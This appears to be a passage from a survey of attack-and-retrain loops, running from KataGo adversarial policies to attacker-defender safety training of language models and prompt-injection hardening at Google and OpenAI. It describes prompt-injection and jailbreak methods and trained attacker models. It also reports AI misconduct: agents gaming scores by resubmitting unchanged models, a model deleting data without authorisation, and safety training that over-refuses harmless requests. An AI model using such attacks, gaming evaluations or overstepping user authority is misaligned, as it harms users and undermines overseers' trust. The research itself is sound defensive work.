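When a verifier cannot produce a checkable proof, running a second verifier is a sensible precaution. On the competition's 186 ACAS Xu problems, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT agreed every time, reporting that the property held in 139 and was violated in 47. But verifiers that use similar methods can share mistakes. Another check, built into Act, runs the network on sample inputs and compares the results with the computed bounds. A value outside the bounds reveals an error in the verifier. In the longer term, the organisers want to require tools to supply proofs when they report that a property holds.

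### What random tests show

Random testing gives a weaker but precise guarantee. If a network fails on a fraction p of the inputs from some distribution, the chance that it passes n independent tests drawn from that distribution is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 3/n, this is about e⁻³, or 5%. After n tests without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

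The steering controller that Kresse and colleagues repaired had shown no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 simulated runs. If those runs were independent, they are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%. Limiting the rate to one in a billion would take three billion runs without a failure.

The bound applies only to the distribution that supplied the tests. It gives little assurance against an adversary who chooses the inputs, or about a network used in a new setting. It also requires that training did not use the test inputs. If a retraining loop draws a fresh batch of tests each round and stops at the first batch with no failures, a bad network gets several chances to pass. Keeping 95% confidence overall across up to 20 rounds requires raising the bound from 3/n to ln(20/0.05)/n, or about 6/n.

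Tests have one advantage over most proofs because they can run the deployed program itself, with its rounding, compiled code and quantised weights.

A failed attack gives no comparable bound on the failure rate, even if it tests far more inputs. Suppose an attack starts from ten independent random inputs, and the property holds at all ten. These starting points alone show with 95% confidence that counterexamples make up less than about 26% of the allowed set. The thousands of steps that follow do not tighten this bound, because each step follows the gradient from the previous one and so is not an independent random sample.

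The competition results show that an attack can fail even when violations exist. SuperSimple, which relies on an attack to find violations, found most of those in the main track but none on SoundnessBench, where α,β-CROWN found 45.

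## Controlled experiments without a verifier: Go programs and language models

No verifier can handle a language model or a program that plays Go at superhuman strength. Researchers can still run the retraining loop on such systems by replacing the verifier with an *attacker*, usually another trained network, that supplies failures, and a *judge* that decides what counts as a failure. For language models, the judge is normally also a language model. Because there is no proof to show that retraining is finished, the loop usually ends when the budget runs out.

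Retraining works much as before, and stored attacks can serve as the counterexample pool. But the new loop lacks three things that the theory relied on:

- **A bounded input set.** A language model accepts any text up to some length. There are finitely many such texts, but far too many to search, and they have no natural distance under which correcting one text also protects its neighbours. The packing bounds from the section on stopping conditions therefore don't help.
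- **An exact property.** No formula defines a harmful answer. The judge's score takes the place of the satisfaction function, and it can be wrong in both directions.
- **Completeness.** A failed attack is no proof, as with adversarial training of image classifiers.

A language model also has to answer harmless requests, so safety training causes a regression when it makes the model refuse one it used to answer.

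### Nine rounds of attack and retraining in Go

The rules of Go determine the winner, so the judge makes no mistakes and any remaining problems come from the attacker or the retraining. The experiments use KataGo, an open-source program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Search is measured in *visits* per move, and 64 visits are enough for superhuman play.

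In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker that won 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The attacker loses to human amateurs, so its wins come from a fault in KataGo, which misjudges groups of stones that form a closed ring.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's training games from positions of this kind. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the result. KataGo no longer lost to the original attacker, but a newly trained one beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games at 4,096 visits. Another, which exploited a different weakness, won 91% of games at 512 visits. The developer added positions from both to the training data, and their win rates against the May 2024 version fell to 3% and 0%. A third new attacker then beat that version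 in 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

Tseng and colleagues also ran the loop themselves, starting from the 2022 version of KataGo and the original attacker. Each of the nine rounds had two steps:

1. Retrain the program until its win rate against the latest attacker stops improving. It plays 18% of its training games against that attacker and the rest against itself.
2. Train the attacker further against the retrained program, until it wins most games or reaches a computing limit.

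The training data still included the games from all earlier rounds, although the researchers had not planned this. Keeping those games probably helps explain why each version of the program also resisted the earlier attackers. The table shows the final version's results.

| Attacker | Visits per move by the program | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Round 8, used in the last retraining | 300 | about 3% |
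| Round 9, trained against the final program | 4,096 | 59% |
| Round 9, trained against the final program | 65,536 | 42% |
| First new attacker, trained outside the loop | 512 | 81% |
| First new attacker, trained outside the loop | 4,096 | 4% |
| Second new attacker, trained outside the loop | 512 | 91% |

The first new attacker needed less than 5% of the computing time used for the final program. Retraining still gave partial protection, since both new attackers did badly when the program searched more, but the round 9 attacker kept winning even then.

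The nine rounds also show that an attack can fail while the program is still vulnerable. In rounds 5, 6 and 8, the attacker did poorly against the program at 16 or more visits. A loop that stopped at the first failed attack might have ended in round 5 and reported success. But the round 9 attacker beat every earlier version of the program, including the versions from those three rounds, even when they searched a lot. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had got stuck in local minima.

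Retraining also weakened the program's ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the original KataGo won 66% of its games against the final version. Some of this decline may have occurred because the researchers switched off several of KataGo's usual training options to keep the code simple.

All the attackers in the loop exploited rings of stones, which varied in size, position and the stones inside them. Human amateurs can defend against all of these attacks. The program apparently learned to handle particular shapes without learning the general rule. A Go program built on a transformer lost 78% of its games to an attacker of the same kind, so the first program's convolutional architecture was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues mention concurrent work in which a hybrid of the two architectures was more robust but still vulnerable.

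They remain fairly hopeful about training on many more attacks, because defending against any *fixed* attacker took little computation. Finding the attacks was the bottleneck and took 18 times as much computation as the retraining.

### Language models: from rounds to joint training

MART (Ge et al., 2023) is an early version of the loop for language models. One model writes prompts that draw unsafe responses from a second model, which then trains on safe responses to the same prompts. The two steps alternate for several rounds.

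*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGame, a method first released in December 2025 that trains an attacker model and a defender model at the same time. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request without changing its meaning, and the defender answers it. A judge picks the better of two answers, and training makes that answer more likely.

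For harmful requests, the defender should deflect by offering safe, related information, and the attacker tries to get it to comply. For harmless requests, the defender should comply, and the attacker tries to get it to deflect. Paulus and colleagues did not reward the attacker whenever the defender does badly, because the attacker could then succeed by making the defender produce gibberish.

The researchers trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B. In the table, the attack rows show the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer. PAIR and GCG are automated attacks that the researchers ran on the finished models, and DAN is a fixed collection of prompts. WildJailbreak and XSTest contain harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

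| Test | Qwen, before → after | Llama, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| AdvGame's own attacker, ten attempts | 55.6% → 11.3% | 34.4% → 9.7% |
| PAIR | 45.0% → 7.2% | 42.5% → 9.1% |
| GCG | 61.6% → 25.3% | 42.8% → 24.4% |
| DAN | 36.3% → 10.3% | 49.3% → 42.0% |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 100% → 94.4% | 98.8% → 69.9% |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 82.4% → 81.2% | 84.4% → 88.0% |
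| MMLU | 71.8% → 71.8% | 69.3% → 69.1% |

The protection carried over well to PAIR, which was not used in training. It carried over less well to GCG, whose attacks need not be readable text, and for Llama it hardly carried over to DAN at all. General knowledge did not decline.

Paulus and colleagues describe the loss of compliance as slight, which is fair for Qwen but not for Llama, which refused 30% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests after training, up from about 1%. Llama refused fewer of the harmless XSTest requests than before, so testing on only one set of harmless requests can miss a large regression.

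### Alternating training with GRPO

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, alternate between the two models every ten training steps. They use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which generates several responses to the same request, scores them, and makes those with above-average scores more likely. GPT-4.1 is the judge. The defender gets credit for safe answers to harmful requests and for helpful answers to harmless ones, so if it refuses everything, it gets no credit on the harmless requests.

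The attacker trains alone first. If both models start untrained, the defender quickly dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. During joint training, the attacker's reward fell as the defender's safety score rose, and both levelled off after about 500 steps.

The researchers then tested the defender, again Qwen2.5-7B, on collections of attacks not used in its training. They had trained it against a 7-billion-weight attacker in one run and a 14-billion-weight attacker in another.

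| Test | Before | Trained against 7B attacker | Trained against 14B attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, HarmBench | 18.8% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 85.9% | 31.7% | 21.2% |
| Attack success, DAN | 39.3% | 25.7% | 24.0% |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 99.2% | 95.6% | 88.8% |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 95.6% | 95.6% | 93.6% |
| MMLU | 73.5% | 73.4% | 73.3% |

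Training against the larger attacker made the defender safer, but it also made the defender refuse more harmless requests. DAN prompts still worked about a quarter of the time. The attacker had settled on a few ways of framing requests, and Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect this lack of variety is the reason. Two techniques meant to keep the attacker's outputs varied did not solve the problem.

They also report that their defenders answer more harmless XSTest requests than AdvGame's, but the figures don't support this comparison. They took AdvGame's results from the paper by Paulus and colleagues, in which the untrained Qwen model answered only 82.4% of these requests, compared with 95.6% in their own test. Relative to the untrained model in the same test, AdvGame's score fell by 1.2 points, and the score of the defender trained against the 14B attacker fell by 2.0.

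### Choosing the attacks and training method anew each round

ReSI, a system from October 2026, returns to separate rounds but does not fix the training recipe in advance. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI*, describe a round as follows:

1. Three automated attack methods attack the current model, and a judge confirms which attacks succeeded.
2. Short trial runs combine the attacks from each source with each of three training methods. Up to two combinations go on to full training.
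3. Each fully trained candidate has to pass a gate. It must resist attacks better than the current model, and its scores for answering harmless requests and following instructions may be at most three percentage points below those of the *original* model. If a candidate fails, the system can revise the recipe up to three times.
4. The passing candidate with the largest safety gain becomes the current model. If none passes, the loop stops.

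Comparing candidates with the original model prevents small losses from adding up over several rounds. In one round for the Qwen model, the gate rejected a candidate whose instruction-following score had dropped from 98% to 92%. Further training with a different method raised the score to 96%, and the new version passed.

The gate is coarse, however, because it normally uses only 50 harmless requests. If the original model answers all 50, a candidate may refuse at most one. A candidate that refuses 5% of harmless requests overall would still pass 28% of the time, and the system tries many candidates.

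The table shows the results for four models. The WildJailbreak attacks resemble those in the training data, while X-Teaming is an automated multi-turn attack that ReSI did not use in training.

| Model | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, X-Teaming | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11.1% → 0.5% | 80.5% → 17.0% | 96.0% → 98.8% | 85.7% → 84.9% |
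| Ministral-3-14B | 85.2% → 2.6% | 100% → 27.7% | 96.0% → 93.2% | 73.4% → 70.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 35.2% → 0.7% | 98.7% → 37.7% | 96.4% → 98.4% | 87.2% → 86.3% |
| Safin-1 | 2.1% → 0.4% | 64.8% → 43.4% | 88.4% → 85.6% | 77.1% → 79.4% |

X-Teaming gives the best evidence that the protection extends to new attacks. On a third test, H-CoT, attack success fell from 72–100% to 0–18%. But Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they also used H-CoT requests and some XSTest requests to select the models, so those results are not independent. Each result comes from a single run.

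All four loops stopped after one to three accepted updates because no further candidate passed the gate. X-Teaming still succeeded against 17% to 43% of its targets when the loops stopped.

It is unclear how much the choice of a new recipe in each round contributes. MAGIC, which trains an attacker and a defender together with a fixed procedure, did exactly as well as ReSI against X-Teaming on the Qwen model. On Ministral and DeepSeek, MAGIC did far worse, leaving attack success at 79% and 97%. But ReSI also had more sources of attacks and tried several recipes, and either could explain the difference.

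### Does simultaneous training work better than rounds?

Paulus and colleagues argue that alternating between attacker and defender is inefficient and can be unstable, but the experiments in their main text do not compare simultaneous training with an alternating version of the same method.

Bullwinkel and colleagues come closest to a direct test. They trained three defenders with a switch every ten steps and three with a switch at every step, which is almost simultaneous. Average attack success was lower against the ten-step defenders in each case, at 4.9% versus 6.0% on HarmBench, 21.8% versus 22.9% on WildJailbreak, and 22.9% versus 28.2% on DAN. These differences are no larger than the variation between runs of the same version, so the test shows no clear advantage for either. It also provides little evidence about long rounds like those in Go, where each side trained until it stopped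 improving or reached its limit.

In one AdvGame experiment with Qwen, the attacker learned to produce requests in the right format but not to make them more effective. Attack success on WildJailbreak still fell from 69.6% to 16.6%, compared with 8.5% when the attacker kept improving, so most of the gain did not require the attacker to improve. The choice of which model versions generate the training texts mattered more. AdvGame normally uses a running average of recent versions of each model, and using only the latest versions left attack success at 49.5%.

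### How the judge's errors enter training

If the judge misses a harmful answer, the failure never reaches the removal step. If it flags an acceptable answer, training corrects it needlessly and may teach the model to refuse.

False alarms make up a larger share of the judge's reports as retraining reduces the number of real failures. Suppose a judge misses 10% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable ones. If 500 of 1,000 answers are harmful at first, the judge reports 450 real failures and 10 false ones. If retraining reduces the harmful answers to 10 of 1,000, it reports 9 real failures and about 20 false ones, so more than two thirds of the new counterexamples are mistakes. Even a perfect model would produce about 20 reports per 1,000 answers, so a loop that ends only when the judge reports no failures would probably never stop.

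Training can also make the judge's errors more frequent. The defender is rewarded for any answer the judge accepts, so training also reinforces answers that the judge wrongly accepts. Bullwinkel and colleagues guard against one such error with a fixed rule that withholds the reward if more than 30% of the letters in the defender's answer to an English request come from a non-Latin script.

The AdvGame experiments suggest that this problem can be serious. Paulus and colleagues replaced their usual judge, which compares two answers, with one that scores each answer separately. The scores during training looked better, but in later tests attack success rose from 4.7% to 14.1% on HarmBench and from 8.5% to 30.8% on WildJailbreak. They see this as a sign that models can exploit separate scores more easily. The training scores would not have revealed the rise in attack success, because they came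 from the judge the models were trained to satisfy.

Using a different judge for the final tests offers some protection against the training judge's blind spots. Paulus and colleagues trained with open models as judges and tested with GPT-4o. In ReSI, GPT-4o confirms the attacks, helps to select the updated models and scores the final safety tests, so a blind spot in GPT-4o would affect all three.

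ReSI also defines a successful attack narrowly. The judge, GPT-4o, scores answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counts as a success. Its instructions define a 4 as an answer that contains explicitly prohibited content but does not fully carry out the request. Qwen's final WildJailbreak result of 0.45% means that 9 of 2,000 answers received a 5, and some of the other 1,991 may still have contained prohibited content.

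## Developers' reports on language models in use

Companies that release language models also retrain them on attacks, on a much larger scale than in academic attacker–defender experiments. Their reports mostly concern *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email, a web page or a file. A model that follows these instructions might send a user's private data to a stranger. The companies usually choose and run the tests themselves, and outsiders cannot see most of the training data.

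### Google's old and new attacks on Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google hardened Gemini 2.5. Google's researchers wrote realistic conversations in which the model used tools such as email, and automated attack programs added hidden instructions that made it leak private data. For each successful attack, the researchers generated a response that ignored the hidden instructions and did what the user asked. They trained the model on these responses and also used reinforcement learning.

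Gemini's developers first replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 but 18% on Gemini 2.5. The developers then ran three attack programs from scratch against Gemini 2.5. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded on Gemini 2.0 and 2.5.

| Attack program | Email tool, used in training | Calendar tool, not used in training |
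|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

The researchers say they would have reached the wrong conclusion if they had used only the replayed attacks. Using only Beam Search would also have misled them, because it never succeeded with the calendar tool, while TAP succeeded almost every time.

They report an average reduction of about 47%. This figure is in percentage points, since the six success rates fell from an average of 89% to 42%, a relative reduction of slightly more than half.

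Gemini 2.5 ran without external filters in these tests, so the change came from the model itself. But it differs from Gemini 2.0 in many ways besides this training, and the researchers suspect that its greater general ability made some attacks harder to stop. They did not test Gemini 2.5 without the additional training, so the table can't show how much that training contributed.

### How OpenAI trained an attacker

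Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a language model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models. GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5 and learned by *self-play*, in which an attacker and several defenders train at the same time. Each training step works as follows:

1. The program picks a task for a defender, such as researching a question on the web, and a goal for the attacker, such as making the defender leak data.
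2. It also sets what the attacker may change, typically one tool result or a few unimportant files.
3. The attacker tries drafts on the defender, sees the results, and submits a final version.
4. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, and the attacker gets no reward for them.
5. The defender carries out its task with the attack in place. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one if it ignores the attack and completes the task.
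6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

In training against prompt injections, a defender that refuses every task gets no reward, because the reward depends on finishing the work. In many of these tasks, a short program can check whether the attack succeeded, for instance by testing whether the defender revealed a secret number. This avoids some of the errors that a language-model judge makes. Training against *jailbreaks*, which try to get harmful help that the model should refuse, still relies on a scoring guide to rate how harmful the answer is.

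When trained against a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow kind of attack, so Wallace and colleagues trained it against many defenders. In a trial with nine fixed defenders, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for weaknesses specific to each defender.

Their best evidence for self-play comes from a smaller experiment. They trained a small GPT-5 model against a fixed attacker, a fixed attacker that could test its drafts, and an attacker that kept learning. The defender became most robust, and improved fastest, against the attacker that kept learning. This comparison covers only *direct* prompt injections, in which a message in the chat tries to override higher-priority instructions.

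The full GPT-Red run used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), compares the attacker with people who had taken part in a public attack competition. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios against GPT-5.1, while the human attackers succeeded in 13%.

Part of this advantage came from testing drafts on the target. GPT-5.5 without special training did about as well as the humans when it had to submit a single attack, and much better when it could test drafts first. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not consider.

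GPT-Red also succeeded against a live system, an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the machine to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and to cancel another customer's order.

### The effect on GPT-5.6

After GPT-Red finished training, OpenAI used it to generate attacks for the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6. Earlier versions of the attacker contributed to previous models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. Each round of this loop therefore takes about as long as developing a new model.

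Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also kept back one dataset from each area of use, and the whole area of agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs programs. The main results were:

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| Stronger attacks, new datasets and coding | Resisted more than 50%, and up to 89%, depending on the test |
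| GPT-Red attacking afresh in the competition's scenarios | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Human attacks from the competition | Resisted all of them, after the correction of one grading error |
| One hard class of direct injections | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. On OpenAI's hardest direct-injection benchmark, Sol failed one sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier.

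The test in the second row ran without system-level protections, so they do not explain its result. But GPT-5.6 differs from its predecessors in other training and general ability, which could. Isolating the effect of GPT-Red's attacks would require results for a version of GPT-5.6 trained without them, and OpenAI has published none.

The jailbreak results provide a rough substitute for that comparison. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, multi-turn attacks and attacks through images. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol resists multi-turn jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5 when tested without the full set of production safeguards. If general ability alone had made Sol more robust, its resistance to jailbreaks would probably have improved too. The contrast therefore suggests that the targeted training helped, but the tests are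 too different to confirm this.

New attacks by GPT-Red are a harder test than Google's replayed ones, because GPT-Red can adjust each attack to the model it is attacking. But GPT-Red's training only covered models up to GPT-5.5. In the Go experiments, the final program nearly always beat the attacker from its last retraining but often lost to one trained afterwards. OpenAI's main results don't include the equivalent test, which would be to train a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6.

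A persistent attacker can have a good chance of success even when each attempt is unlikely to work. The Decoder's news report *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* gives a success rate of about 3.8% for stronger injections and notes that many would succeed over hundreds of attempts. If every attempt had an independent 3.8% chance, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 18 attempts and a 98% chance in 100. But the successes may be concentrated in a few scenarios, in which case repeated attempts would help much less in the others.

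OpenAI says the training did not affect normal capabilities, and says it also checked whether the model refuses legitimate requests. The announcement gives no scores for either.

OpenAI ran these tests itself, though outsiders supplied some of the test material, including the human attacks from the competition. The system card also lists outside testing, some of it by the UK AI Security Institute, but that testing covered jailbreaks and the wider safeguards. There seems to have been no independent test of GPT-5.6's resistance to prompt injection since its release.

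### Failures that came back

Readers can follow some failures across versions in the system card. The table shows the share of acceptable results on tests that OpenAI deliberately made difficult, so the scores do not reflect everyday use. The two injection tests use known kinds of attack.

| Test (columns give the GPT version) | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection through connected services | 64.9% | 97.1% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
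| Injection through search and other tools | 42.3% | 56.8% | 69.7% | not reported | 91.0% |
| Simulated mental health conversations | 75.3% | 97.5% | 98.5% | 82.0% | 99.1% |
| Simulated self-harm conversations | 90.4% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| Gore | 80.0% | 87.7% | 83.1% | 80.0% | 70.8% |

Resistance to injection rose with each version, but the other scores did not rise consistently. The mental health score fell sharply in GPT-5.5 and recovered in GPT-5.6, while the self-harm score fell and stayed low.

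Some of the changes may be noise. The gore scores are all consistent with a test of 65 conversations, and if that was the test's size, Sol's score was only six conversations lower than GPT-5.5's. The smaller GPT-5.6 models' scores of 60.0% and 58.5% are harder to attribute to chance.

OpenAI's August supplement, *GPT-5.6* (2026), reports another regression. The updated Sol scored 90.1% on the self-harm conversations, a statistically significant drop from the 96.7% scored by the ChatGPT model it replaced. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses in online experiments and says it will investigate the discrepancy. The score for sexual content also fell, from 97.0% to 91.4%. OpenAI relies on an additional system-level safeguard to keep graphic sexual material from users, so the released product may be safer than the model alone.

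A score can also change when a developer replaces one safeguard with another. OpenAI had used cautious instructions to stop earlier models from overwriting users' data, but it trained GPT-5.6 to avoid this without them. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided overwriting data in 83% of tests, compared with 88% for GPT-5.5. Both models completed 44% of tasks correctly without overwriting anything.

The system card reports that, in simulations of coding work inside OpenAI, Sol more often took serious actions that users had not authorised, such as deleting data. OpenAI suspects that Sol's greater persistence is partly responsible. These figures don't link any of the regressions to the training against prompt injection, because each version changed in many ways at once.

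### Automated researchers at Anthropic

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used AI agents to automate much of the loop. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to retrain other models to correct ten kinds of failure, including deception, jailbreaks, prompt injection and *sycophancy* (agreeing with a user's false belief). Most of the target models were small and had public weights. The method uses only retraining, without filters.

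For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, received its scores on three to five benchmarks, and tried again. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

> (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that achieves 90% on one benchmark and 40% on another has a mean of 60%, but a zero on either benchmark makes the mean zero. The evaluation also rejected methods that clearly reduced mathematical ability, general knowledge or instruction-following, although it could miss small losses.

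Anthropic reports that the best methods achieved 26% to 96% of the possible improvement, depending on the failure. These figures are somewhat too high, because each is the best of many noisy results. Of the 1,601 methods, the monitors flagged 39 for cheating, and 26 of these involved resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of scoring higher by chance.

For each failure, the top-ranked methods also beat the original models on a further benchmark that the agents had never seen, which is better evidence of a real improvement. When agents trained towards only one benchmark, their results did not carry over, so varied tests seem to matter here.

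In an experiment closer to a released product, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's safety training. The agent worked on all ten failures together because correcting one can worsen another, and the evaluation rejected any method that significantly worsened one of them. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version achieved 65% of the possible improvement, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

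The winning method used about 2,400 training examples. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production training, but that comparison is generous because production training has to cover far more than ten failures. The 65% figure is not an independent result because it comes from Petri, the same automated audit that the agent was trying to improve on. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the gains last through further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

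Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) report in *A3* that their agent, an earlier system with a similar approach, used automated fine-tuning to reduce sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak.

All these systems need a test that reveals the failure. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic says its pre-release audits had not warned it of such serious misalignment. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that has no solution within the permitted targets. The company found less biased reasoning in its newer models and suspects updated training is the reason, but it could not identify a single cause of the incidents. It also says finding the most worrying behaviour before release remains difficult.
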